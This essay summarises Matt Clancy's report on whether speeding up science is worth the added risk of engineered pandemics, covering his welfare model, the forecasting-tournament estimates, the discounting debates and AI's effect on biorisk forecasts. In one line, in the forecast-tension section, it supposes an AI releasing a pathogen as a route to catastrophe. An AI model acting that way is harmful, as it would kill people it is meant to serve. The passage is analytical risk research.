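# Matt Clancy on whether faster science is good for the world, given the risk of catastrophe

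## What did Clancy ask, and how does his model weigh a year of science?

Metascience is the study and reform of how societies fund and organise science, to make it faster or better. People in the field mostly take for granted that faster science is good for the world, since science has done so much to raise incomes and save lives. The economist Matt Clancy spent about a year checking whether this is true. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) weighs the health and income that a year of research brings against the deaths that would follow if research also let more people engineer pandemics.

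Clancy starts by imagining a philanthropist who pays for trials of better ways to award research grants, or for new kinds of research organisation. The funding speeds up science, and people grow healthier and richer. But a discovery that lets individuals build powerful new biological weapons also arrives sooner, and the harm from it could far outweigh these benefits. The timing could make matters worse if artificial intelligence, developing mostly outside universities, was about to transform society and supply a defence against such weapons. In that case, the funding would cause the weapons to arrive before the defence rather than after it, and people would die whom a short delay would have saved.

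Clancy joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in November 2022 to lead its programme on innovation policy, and some of his new colleagues worried that the programme might do harm. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he recalled that at first he thought the value of science was obvious and was frustrated that others did not. Then he came to suspect that his own field, the economics of innovation, had a blind spot. Science also produced nuclear weapons, and nothing guarantees that the next discoveries will be as beneficial as most past ones. Whether faster science is good for the world mattered for Open Philanthropy's grants, because reforms like better peer review speed up safe and dangerous research together. It was never going to obstruct science, but a bad result could have led it to spend its money elsewhere.

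Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Clancy still works there as program director for Abundance & Growth, a fund that aims to speed up economic growth and scientific progress, which he took over in March 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *Matt Clancy*). The 2024 report gives his own views, which are not necessarily his employer's.

### Switching science off for a year

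Clancy puts a value on science by comparing two futures, one in which science carries on as usual and one in which it stops for a year and then resumes. He borrowed the idea from the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, who asked in 2020 what society would lose if all research and development stopped for one year. Clancy pauses only science, meaning inquiry into how the world works, so companies can still invent products during that year.

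At first, hardly anyone in the second future notices. Decades later, the technologies that the missing year would have made possible arrive late. Growth dips for one year and then returns to its usual rate, but from a lower base, so everyone stays slightly poorer than they would have been. Improvements in health are delayed in the same way.

A year without science has one gain to weigh against these losses, because it delays the start of what Clancy calls the time of perils by a year. He assumes that this period will begin at some date when new biological capabilities raise everyone's yearly risk of death. The peril rate, written d, is the extra yearly chance that a person dies from an engineered pandemic during this period.

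In Clancy's model, delaying the danger has value even if it is coming anyway, because the world may change beyond recognition in the meantime, for instance through AI. Each year of delay then means one less year of exposure to the danger, and if the change comes first, humanity may never be exposed.

Clancy does not model catastrophes caused by AI itself, because a handful of large companies drive progress in AI, and they work outside the academic system that metascience tries to improve. Fundamental advances in the life sciences, by contrast, still come mostly from academic laboratories. The report considers AI only as something that could make biological knowledge easier to misuse or end the period in which past trends hold. The model also leaves out nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and geoengineering, as well as any benefits of science other than health and income, such as the value of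 knowledge for its own sake.

Clancy's result also depends on the assumption that average and additional research are roughly equal in value. Stopping science for a year measures the value of the average research project, while a funder wants to know the value of additional research. In April 2026, Clancy ran a similar thought experiment in the other direction. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* values a single year in which American income per head grows by 2.1% instead of 2% at about $1.2 trillion, counting the benefits but not the dangers.

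### A parent's choice

Before the full model, Clancy presents a simpler one. In it, a parent knows that the time of perils will begin on the day their child is born. The parent cannot prevent it, but can delay it by a year by holding back science. Clancy asks whether they should.

Call the value of a whole lifetime U. One extra year of danger costs the child dU on average. If the child dies there will be no grandchild either, and that life would also have been worth U, so letting science run costs 2dU. The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild enjoys them. Let x be the proportion by which higher income improves the grandchild's life, and y the proportion by which better health and longer life improve it. Together they add (1 + x)(1 + y) − 1, which for small numbers is very nearly x + y. The parent should let science run if

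2dU < (x + y)U

The two sides are equal when d = (x + y)/2. At this break-even level of danger, a year of science does as much harm as good.

To estimate x, Clancy assumes that a year of science leaves incomes 0.25% higher in every later year. On his scale, a year of healthy life at today's income is worth 2 units and a 0.25% rise in income adds 0.0025 units, so x is 0.0025 divided by 2, or 0.125%. To estimate y, he starts with world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years a year. He attributes 56% of that rise, roughly 0.19 years, to science, so a year of science lengthens a life by 0.261%.

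The break-even value is half the sum of 0.125% and 0.261%, which is 0.193%, or about 0.2% a year. In a world of 8 billion people, that is about 16 million additional deaths in an average year. If the parent expects fewer than that, science should go ahead. Clancy doubts that x and y are both much less than half his figures or much more than double them, which puts the break-even value between 0.1% and 0.4%.

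The result depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If great-grandchildren count too, the loss rises to 3dU but the benefit rises to 2(x + y)U, so the break-even value rises to about 0.26%. Each further generation raises it more, because the family faces the extra year of risk only once while every later generation benefits. That reasoning fails if the gains fade, so the full model has to include an assumption about how long they last.

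### What a year of life is worth

The full model replaces the family with everyone on Earth, beginning with 8.05 billion people, and adds up the value of their lives year by year in both futures. For a living person, year t is worth

u(t) = 2 + ln(income in year t ÷ income today)

and for a dead person it is worth zero. The logarithm (ln) means that a given percentage rise in income does the same good for anyone, rich or poor, a rule that Coefficient Giving still applies when it compares grants. Doubling a person's income adds about 0.69 units, roughly a third of what a healthy year is worth. The number 2 comes from Open Philanthropy's own moral assumptions and sets the exchange rate between health and money: one extra year of healthy life counts as much as a 1% raise, lasting a year, for 200 people.

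Clancy acknowledges an awkward consequence of his formula, which is that saving a rich person's life does more good than saving a poor person's, because years lived at a higher income are worth more. He gives everyone alive in a given year the same income, so the problem arises only when comparing people across time. Future people will be richer, but he discounts the future steeply enough that their lives never count for more than those of people today.

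### How long past trends will hold

Clancy sees little moral reason to care less about people because they live later. He discounts the future because he cannot predict it. An epistemic regime, in his vocabulary, is a period in which past trends remain a useful guide to the effects of policy, and p is the yearly chance that the present one continues. He multiplies the value of life in year t by p raised to the power t, the chance that the regime has lasted until then. Whatever lies beyond the regime drops out of the sum, on the assumption that a pause in science would alter neither when the regime ends nor how well people live afterwards. (Extinction breaks that assumption, and he treats it separately.)

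He sets p at 0.98, which makes the yearly chance of a break 2%. Three estimates go into that figure:

- 1.6 percentage points for transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes society. Members of an Open Philanthropy panel had put the probability of human-level general AI by 2043 at anywhere from about 10% to about 45%. Spread over twenty years, that is 0.5% to 2.9% a year, and 1.6% a year comes to 27.5% by 2043.
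- 0.08 points for human extinction from causes other than AI, which Clancy derives from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates of the risks up to 2100.
- 0.3 points for a major economic break. The economist Thomas Philippon found only one lasting shift in the trend of productivity, in the 1930s, since the industrial revolution, which Clancy dates to 1700.

A 2% yearly chance of a new regime means one every 50 years on average. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Clancy for 80,000 Hours, objected that regimes have not changed that often in the past. He agreed, but defended the number by saying that the coming decades look stranger than the last few. Forecasts from the tournament he uses to estimate the biological danger imply a much higher p, the yearly chance that the current regime continues. They put it between 0.993 and 0.9995, but they cover only some of the ways a regime could end. He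 kept p at 0.98 partly out of caution, because a lower p gives more weight to the near future and so strengthens the case for a pause.

About four-fifths of the 2% comes from a forecast about AI, so the parameter goes out of date as quickly as such forecasts do. Someone who gives even odds to transformative AI within ten years should set p near 0.93, which would reduce the weight of distant benefits far more than that of near-term dangers.

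### What the missing year costs

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. Clancy follows the economist Chad Jones in attributing about half of that growth to changes that cannot go on forever, such as rising education and a larger share of people in work, and the remaining 1% a year to technology.

It is harder to estimate how much of the 1% would be lost without a year of science. In a 1994 survey, corporate research managers estimated that about 20% of their projects depended on public research. About 26% of American patents in 2018 cited a scientific article directly, and 61% of those granted between 1975 and 2015 were linked to one at least indirectly, for example by citing another patent that did. But a citation does not prove that the invention needed the article, and inventors would still use older science if they lost a year of new research.

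Clancy assumes that 30% of the value of new technology comes from inventions that depend directly on science, and that these would lose half their progress in the paused year, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Another 50% depends on science indirectly and would lose a fifth of its progress. The total loss is 15% plus 10%, or a quarter, so growth in the paused year drops from 1% to 0.75%. That drop is the 0.25% in the parent's sum.

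The evidence on health is thinner. Studies of falling child mortality attribute 68% to 80% of the improvement to "technical progress", but that category includes everything the researchers could not explain by income, schooling or the number of doctors. Clancy attributes half of all gains in life expectancy directly to science and the other half to economic growth. Since science also produces about an eighth of growth in rich countries (0.25 percentage points out of 2), it indirectly accounts for an eighth of that other half, which brings its total share of the gains to 56%. A year without science therefore sets health back by about seven months.

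In the simplest version of the model, this setback is permanent. The death rate stays above its old path, and yearly population growth falls from 0.6% to 0.5967%. That printed figure looks slightly too high, because losing 56% of a year's improvement would lower growth to 0.5958%, so the simple version seems to understate the health benefit. It overstates the benefit in two other ways, by letting a tiny change in growth compound for centuries and by counting people who are never born as a loss equal to people who die. Clancy built a second version without either feature.

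### Early danger, late benefits

The timing of the benefits and dangers matters as much as their size. In Clancy's model, the time of perils begins in 15 years, a date he infers from the tournament forecasts, but the benefits of this year's science arrive in 74 years. Of those 74 years, 20 are the usual gap between a discovery and the technology built on it in a leading economy, and 54 are the time that technology takes to reach the average person in the world. The 54-year figure is the midpoint between the lag in health, which averages about 48 years over several decades, and the lag in income, which is close to 60. As an example of the health lag, world life expectancy in 2019 matched American life expectancy in 1976.

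An engineered virus built in one advanced country could spread across the world in weeks, so people bear the added danger for 59 years before they get the added income or health. Discounting also shrinks the benefits more than the danger, because the benefits come later. With p at 0.98, the present regime has a 74% chance of surviving to year 15, when the danger starts, but only a 22% chance of surviving to year 74, when the benefits start.

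These choices count against science, and one of them is rather odd. If discoveries take 20 years to become technology, a pause today should come too late to postpone a danger 15 years away. Clancy assumes the pause would postpone it anyway, which may overstate the benefit of pausing.

Subtracting the paused future from the ordinary one leaves four effects of a year of science.

| Effect | What it measures | Direction |
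|---|---|---|
| Peril | Value lost to the extra year of danger before the benefits arrive | Always negative |
| Income | Slightly higher incomes in every later year of life | Always positive |
| Health | Years of life gained from better medicine, less those lost to the extra year of danger | Either |
| Health-income interaction | The added worth of years gained, or lost, in a richer future | Either |

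A higher peril rate lowers the total because it makes the extra year of danger deadlier and leaves fewer people alive later to benefit from science.

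## How dangerous could the new biology be, and whose forecasts should count?

The model's estimate of harm depends on the peril rate. Nobody can measure the death toll of weapons that do not exist yet, so Clancy relies on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Clancy calls its results the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who prefers other numbers.

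### Who took part, and what they expected

The tournament brought together 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what the other teams had concluded. They could revise their forecasts along the way and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. The organisers can't yet reward accuracy about 2100, so they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the others would forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

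Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams counts eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two doctors and one professor among them. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they expect these 14 to worry more about catastrophe than most people in biosecurity do.

The question that matters most for Clancy's model asked for the chance that a single pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years. These are the median answers from the final round:

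| Pathogen and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, biosecurity experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural, biosecurity experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

If there is a time of perils, these answers should show a jump in the yearly risk from engineered pathogens, and they roughly do. The superforecasters' estimate rises from 0.04% a year before 2030 to 0.06% in the following two decades, and the experts' rises from 0.18% to 0.35%. For natural pandemics, the superforecasters expect the risk to fall slightly, and the experts expect a smaller rise. But Clancy calls this weak evidence, because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of opinion within each group. Experts near the pessimistic end of the range put the yearly risk from engineered pathogens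 at about 0.75% before 2030 and lower in the two decades after, so he treats them as thinking that the time of perils has already begun.

### From forecasts to a death rate

To turn the chance of a pandemic by a certain date into a peril rate, Clancy first sets aside futures in which the present epistemic regime ends. A forecaster might give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 only because she expects AI to transform the world first, but his model uses the risk in a world that stays recognisable. He counts the regime as over if something other than an engineered pathogen causes human extinction, or if the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year. Superforecasters put the chance of either by 2100 at 3.65%, and experts put it at 30.1%. The experts' growth forecast comes from the tournament's AI specialists. Clancy then divides each pandemic forecast by the chance that the regime survives,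 which raises the experts' figure for 2100 from 10.25% to 14.6% but hardly changes the superforecasters' 4%.

Next he fits the jump. He assumes that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic stays at one level until the time of perils begins and at a higher level from then on. The forecasts for 2030 fix the lower level. The forecasts for 2050 fix the higher one, but only once he has picked a starting date, because a later jump has to be bigger to produce the same total by 2050. He picks the latest date that does not make the answer swing wildly, which is 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts. The onset in 15 years that he uses in the model is therefore partly his own choice, since no one in the tournament forecast it directly. The superforecasters' yearly risk of a pandemic then doubles from 0.04% to 0.08%, and the experts' goes from 0.18% to 0.58%. (His text also gives the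 last figure as 0.53%, which fits a 2037 start better, but the peril rate comes out nearly the same.)

The experts expected the yearly risk to fall after 2050, so holding it constant at the higher level of 0.58% gives a higher total risk than they forecast. The chance of at least one such pandemic by 2100 would be about 32%, more than twice their adjusted figure. The excess is in the smaller pandemics, because Clancy fits the deadliest ones separately to forecasts for 2100.

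The last step is to assign deaths. Clancy assumes that a pandemic in the range of 1% to 10% of humanity kills 2% on average, and that a larger one short of extinction kills 20%. He works out how often each kind occurs from two further XPT questions, about pathogens that kill more than 10% of people and pathogens that cause extinction. He also assumes that nobody can engineer an extinction-level pathogen before the time of perils begins, which makes delay more valuable. For the experts, the yearly risk of death during the time of perils is then

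0.49% × 2% + 0.067% × 20% + 0.0229% × 100% ≈ 0.046%

People already face some of this risk today, so he subtracts the present level to get the peril rate.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death from an engineered pandemic, now | 0.0020% | 0.0075% |
| The same, during the time of perils | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| Peril rate (d) | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extinction rate (d_x) | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |

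In a world of 8 billion people, the superforecasters' peril rate means about 170,000 additional deaths in an average year, and the experts' rate means about 3.1 million. Clancy compares these with Covid, which killed roughly 0.1% of humanity in 2021. The superforecasters' rate is equivalent to one more pandemic of that size every 48 years, and the experts' to one every 2.5 years. Clancy rounds down the Covid death rate, since the estimate he uses is 10 million deaths among 7.91 billion people, or 0.126%. With that figure, the intervals would be 60 years and a little over three years.

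Well over half of the experts' peril rate comes from the small chance that everyone dies at once, so they do not expect a Covid every few years. Their rate is 18 times the superforecasters' with extinction included and about eight times without it. On extinction alone, the two groups differ by a factor of 143.

### Seven answers

The extinction forecasts are also the least well supported. The organisers left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because they worried that debating them in writing could generate dangerous ideas. Instead, they asked about both in a survey before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons. Williams reports that 73 superforecasters and only seven of the biosecurity experts completed the second survey. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was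 0.01%, down from 0.1% before the tournament. The experts' median was 1%.

The experts' extinction rate, and with it most of their peril rate, depends on the median answer of seven people. Clancy puts the experts' median for a pathogen that kills over 10% of humanity at 4%, while Williams puts it at 3%. Using 3% would lower the experts' peril rate only to about 0.036%.

The experts' answers to narrower questions are hard to reconcile with their high overall estimates. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks by 2050 that kill more than 100,000 people was zero, both for states and for everyone else. The superforecasters expected 0.15 by states and 0.04 by others. The experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than the superforecasters did. Yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill some 80 million people by the same date. Some of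 them may have rounded a small chance down to zero. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or that the experts were thinking of routes they weren't asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

Earlier estimates do not narrow the range much. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from the new biology at 3.3% over a century, and a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.01% for a similar outcome.

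### Clancy's case for the superforecasters

Clancy says he lacks the expertise to judge the biology, so he considers which forecasters to trust. He starts with those who best predicted what others would say, on the theory that they understood the opposing arguments best. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were most accurate at this put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

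Another, more ordinary explanation is that people tend to guess at others' opinions from their own, so anyone with unusual views will guess badly. When most answers are close to zero, nearly all the unusual ones are high, so high forecasters would score poorly whether or not they were right about the world. Even the most accurate experts gave a risk almost three times as high as the most accurate superforecasters did.

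Clancy also argues that people who are pessimistic about one hazard tend to be pessimistic about unrelated ones. XPT participants estimated the chance that natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants who worried most about AI put it at 0.14%, and the third who worried least put it at 0.01%. Views about AI should not change anyone's estimate of asteroids, so at least one group's general outlook is affecting its forecasts. Clancy thinks the experts are more likely to be the biased ones. Pessimists may choose to study catastrophe, whereas he sees no reason why overly optimistic people would do well in forecasting tournaments, where they lose points for bad forecasts. The way the organisers recruited their experts makes such selection more plausible.

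He also looks at forecasters' track records, though he admits there is little evidence. In a 2023 study by David Rhys Bernard, superforecasters and academics did about equally well at predicting the effects of development programmes after two to nine years, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the right answer. For a 2014 report, Gary Ackerman and colleagues asked futurists and biosecurity experts to estimate the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates add up to 1.23 attacks at the low end, 2.75 at the midpoint and 5.4 at the high end, compared with apparently one actual attack.

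One attack is weak evidence that the forecast of 2.75 attacks was too high. If attacks happen independently and that midpoint was right, about a quarter of decades would still have one attack or none. Even if the experts overestimated by a factor of three, that would explain very little of a 143-fold gap.

### How the forecasters have done since

When Clancy wrote, none of the XPT's forecasts had been scored. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gave results for 38 resolved questions, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The correlations between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-run risks were all close to zero.

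On AI, though, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

The same results give a reason, which Clancy had not seen, why complacent people might do well in tournaments. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always bets on the status quo will look good in most years. No question resolved so far could show whether 0.01% or 1% is the better estimate of extinction risk.

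Neither group's record gives us reason to trust it more, and the 3-in-4 chance that Clancy gives to the superforecasters being right looks a little high. The exact odds matter less than one might expect, because even a modest chance that the experts are right accounts for most of the weighted average. With Clancy's odds, the average extinction rate is about 0.006% a year, which is a quarter of the experts' figure and 36 times the superforecasters'.

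### Does AI change the forecasts?

The XPT ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers, so the two groups disagreed much less on this nearer and more concrete question than in the XPT.

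Most participants expected AI to pass that test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025, and AI had probably reached a second of the listed capabilities. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts would now put the risk at 1.5% a year. The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI let half of all non-experts make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders.

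Forecasters did not raise their estimates fivefold once AI passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3's result. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The panel and the definition of an outbreak differed somewhat from the earlier survey's, but respondents seem to have doubted that a high score on a written test would translate into danger.

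A laboratory trial gave some reason to doubt that AI helps novices with the lab work involved in building a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks of this kind. All three tasks were finished by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI. Only about five people in the first group and four in the second finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI.

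Before they saw the results, the forecasters had expected AI to help a good deal, with a median forecast of 12% success without it and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. This is some evidence in favour of trusting superforecasters on a question about biology, but the samples were small and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial changed opinions about the danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

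The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it cannot show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a repeat would find, and the median forecast for novices with AI was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a 2026 repeat instead showed AI raising the success rate from 5% to 25%, the forecasters would put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%.

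## Do the benefits outweigh the danger?

If only deaths count, the benefits of science outweigh the danger by a wide margin on both groups' forecasts. This result is much less secure if the harm of extinction also includes the loss of whatever humanity would have gone on to do.

Clancy gives his results as a social impact multiple, which is the good done by a dollar spent on science divided by the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A multiple of 100 means that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 100 such people. To calculate the multiple, he divides the gain from a year of science by the world's yearly spending on science, which he puts at $357 billion, using basic research as a stand-in for science.

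| | Peril rate (d) | Simple model | Realistic-health model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even value of d | | 0.1545% | 0.1315% |

At the superforecasters' rate, the danger has almost no effect on the value of science. The experts' rate reduces that value by nearly a third but still leaves a large net benefit. For science to do net harm through deaths alone, engineered pandemics would have to kill an extra 10 to 12 million people in an average year, about as many as Covid killed in 2021. The experts' rate implies 3.1 million extra deaths a year.

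When the danger starts matters little. Clancy tests a worst case in which the time of perils begins immediately unless science pauses. Using the experts' rate, this assumption lowers the simple model's multiple by only 5% or 6%.

### Why the realistic model gives a lower figure

The simple model's multiples are almost five times as high as the realistic model's, mainly because science's small effect on population growth compounds for centuries in the simple model. The additional people are richer than people today, so each year of their lives counts for more. Only about a fifth of the 331 comes from income alone.

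In the realistic model, 130 million people are born every year whether or not science pauses, so science affects only how long they live. Clancy fits survival curves to American actuarial data and projections for people born between 1900 and 2100, and assumes the world follows the American path about 24 years behind. Gains in lifespan shrink over time, nobody lives past 120, and the population levels off at around 13 billion. After a pause, the chance of surviving to a given age is a weighted average of that year's figure and the previous year's, with 56% of the weight on the previous year's.

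Delaying the danger also does less lasting good in this model. People who are alive when the time of perils would have begun get one more safe year. Anyone born later spends a whole life in the time of perils either way, so the pause's only effect on them is to make them slightly poorer and less healthy.

Clancy prefers the realistic model, and his best single estimate is about 60. The model fits official population forecasts better and depends less on what happens centuries from now. It also makes the health benefits of science about as large as the income benefits, which agrees with the economist William Nordhaus's 2005 finding that longer lives were worth about as much as the growth in all other consumption. However, the model leaves out any effect science has on how many people are born. Readers who think a larger population is good should therefore expect the true value to lie between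 the two models' estimates.

### Late benefits and short horizons

In the first version of the report, from December 2023, Clancy's preferred multiple was between 220 and 230, assuming that the benefits of new science reach the whole world after 20 years. The May 2024 revision adds the 54-year lag in diffusion, so the benefits start in year 74.

That change is enough to explain most of the fall. With a 2% yearly chance that the present epistemic regime ends, a benefit that arrives 54 years later keeps only 0.98^54, or about a third, of its value. In the simple model, population growth makes up for some of the loss, and the multiple with no perils drops from 645 to 331. The realistic model has little population growth to offset the delay, and its multiple drops from 239 to 69. The break-even peril rates fell too, from 0.32% to 0.1545% in the simple model and from 0.49% to 0.1315% in the realistic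 one. (The revised text still says that the realistic model has the higher break-even value, which was true only of the first version.)

Because the benefits come so late, the results depend heavily on the 2% yearly chance of a new regime, which is based mostly on AI forecasts from 2023. The table shows the results of putting different values into the equation for Clancy's simple model. Only the first row is his own result.

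| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Multiple with no perils | Break-even value of d |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 331 | 0.154% |
| 3% | 54 | 0.064% |
| 4% | 14 | 0.029% |
| 5% | 4 | 0.014% |
| 7% | 0.5 | 0.0034% |

The multiple is about 80 times smaller in the 5% row than in the first row. At 5%, the present regime has a 46% chance of lasting until the danger starts in year 15, but only a 2% chance of lasting until the benefits start in year 74. The calculation therefore reduces the benefits much more than the danger.

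The experts' peril rate of 0.0385% exceeds the break-even value if the yearly chance of a new regime is above about 3.6%, or roughly even odds of one within 20 years. In that case, a year of science does more harm than good on the experts' forecasts, even if extinction counts as no worse than a large number of deaths. The realistic model starts from a lower break-even value, so its threshold would probably be below 3.6%.

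Clancy's conclusion held across the range of AI forecasts he had in 2023. The most confident member of Open Philanthropy's panel gave human-level AI a 45% chance by 2043, which puts the break-even value near 0.05%, still above the experts' peril rate. But in late 2026, many people who work on AI see a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, which corresponds to the last row of the table. In that row, a dollar spent on science does less good than a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000. The superforecasters' peril rate of 0.0021% is still below the break-even value, but no longer far below it.

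These multiples are low because the model excludes benefits that arrive after the regime ends. They don't imply that science would stop being useful after an AI transformation. Anyone who thinks today's biology would still help people in a transformed world has reason to distrust the lower rows.

Faster diffusion would also restore much of the value. If new technology reached everyone as soon as it reached the leading economies, the benefits would start in year 20. At a 5% yearly chance of a new regime, the multiple would then be about 44 instead of 4, and the break-even peril rate would rise back to about 0.15%. AI could plausibly both end the present regime sooner and spread new medicines faster while it lasts. The balance between these two effects matters more to the result than the dispute over how many people ordinary engineered pandemics would kill.

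### Adding extinction

If everyone dies in a pandemic, there is no next regime, so the value of what comes after the present one can no longer drop out of the sum. Clancy therefore subtracts a penalty from the gain:

net value of a year of science = gain − d_x × k × E

Here d_x is the extinction rate, E is the value of everything that follows the present regime, and k is the chance that humanity, having survived the extra year of danger, goes on to reach the next regime. On both groups' forecasts, k is at least 0.98. So the penalty is very nearly the chance of extinction in one extra year multiplied by the value of the future, and science breaks even when

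E ≈ gain ÷ d_x

Clancy measures E in years of present world welfare, where one year is the total value of a year of life for everyone now alive. In the realistic model, the gain from a year of science is about 0.03 of these years using the superforecasters' peril rate and 0.021 using the experts', or between eight and eleven days of life for everyone on Earth. Dividing 0.021 by the experts' extinction rate of 0.0229% gives a little over 90 years, and the exact formula gives 95.

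| Break-even value of the future, in years of present world welfare | Realistic-health model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (d_x = 0.00016%) | 19,000 | 91,000 |
| Biosecurity experts (d_x = 0.0229%) | 95 | 472 |

If the future is worth more than the figure in the table, the risk of losing it outweighs the health and income that science brings. Under the experts' forecasts, anyone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries in something like its present state should prefer the pause. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the pause is better only if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years of the present world.

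These thresholds are somewhat too low. Clancy calculates the penalty as if the time of perils began today, but he takes the gain from a model in which it begins in 15 years. There is a 26% chance that the regime will have ended by then, in which case the extra year of danger never comes. Allowing for this raises all four thresholds by about a third, and the two in the realistic model become roughly 130 and 26,000 years.

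Shorter AI timelines lower the thresholds much further because they shrink the gain. With a 5% yearly chance of a new regime, the superforecasters' threshold in the simple model falls from 91,000 years to about 1,000 by the same formula. On the experts' forecasts, there is no threshold to calculate because science already does more harm than good on deaths alone.

Clancy illustrates this with the economist Tyler Cowen, who has said that a human population of around 10 billion will probably last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view should take the risk of extinction seriously if the experts are right, but need not make it the main concern if the superforecasters are. But if people in the next regime are ten times as rich as today, each year of their lives is worth 2 + ln(10), or about 4.3 units instead of 2, so fewer than 9,000 such years are enough to reach the superforecasters'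 threshold.

### How much should the distant future count?

Whether 19,000 years is a lot depends on how steeply one discounts the future. Clancy calculates the yearly discount rate at which the future would be worth the break-even amount, assuming a constant population and incomes that grow by 1% a year. The rate is 1.4% on the experts' forecasts and 0.05% on the superforecasters'. (The revised text prints a discount factor of 0.99526 beside the 1.4%, but that figure is left over from the first version, where the experts' rate was 0.47%.)

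He compares these with two rates that economists have used for the long run. Tom Davidson used 0.2% in a 2022 report on the returns to productivity growth, and American government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1% for effects in the most distant future. Both rates are below 1.4%, so Clancy accepts that reasonable people would prefer a pause if the experts are right. But they are also well above 0.05%, so he concludes that someone relying on the superforecasters' forecasts would need an extremely low discount rate to prefer a pause.

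Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to this reasoning in the comments on *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* (Clancy, 2024), a forum post that summarises the report. A constant yearly discount reduces the value of the future exponentially. At 0.47% a year, a civilisation 10,000 years away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of one today. Habryka argued that by that logic, people 10,000 years ago should have given up everything since then for a slightly better meal for one person.

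Other commenters defended discounting. One argued that effects 10,000 years away should count for less because nobody can predict what today's choices will do by then. Another pointed out that a constant yearly risk of extinction produces this kind of exponential decline, because the chance of surviving t years is the yearly chance of survival raised to the power t. A third doubted that prehistoric people had the power to make such a trade. One commenter also argued that future people will be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar, but withdrew the point after someone replied that it applies to money, not to whether those people exist.

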